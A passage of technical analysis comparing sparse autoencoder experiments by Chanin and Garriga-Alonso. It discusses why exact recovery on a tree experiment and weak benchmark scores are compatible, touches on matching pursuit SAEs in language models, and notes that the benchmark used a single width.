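The tree experiment had as many dimensions as features, so at zero cosine similarity there were no chance overlaps to exploit. It also let the encoder stop once it had explained a sample, whereas the benchmark required a fixed number of choices. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left out early stopping because it complicated training and hadn't been shown to help. The exact recovery on the tree and the poor scores on the benchmark are therefore compatible, but the experiments don't separate the effect of superposition from that of the stopping rule. Chanin's *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025) reports similar results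 in language models, with good reconstruction, worse detection of known concepts than standard autoencoders, and what looked like a strong tendency towards absorption.

The benchmark can't show how width affects either design because every autoencoder had 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied superposition, correlation, firing rates, magnitudes and hierarchy. In one test they also varied the number of features from 128 to about a million, but only to measure how fast the generator runs. The MAIS-O43 protocol uses three widths, so it would allow a comparison across widths, but its published runs used only the basic L1 design.
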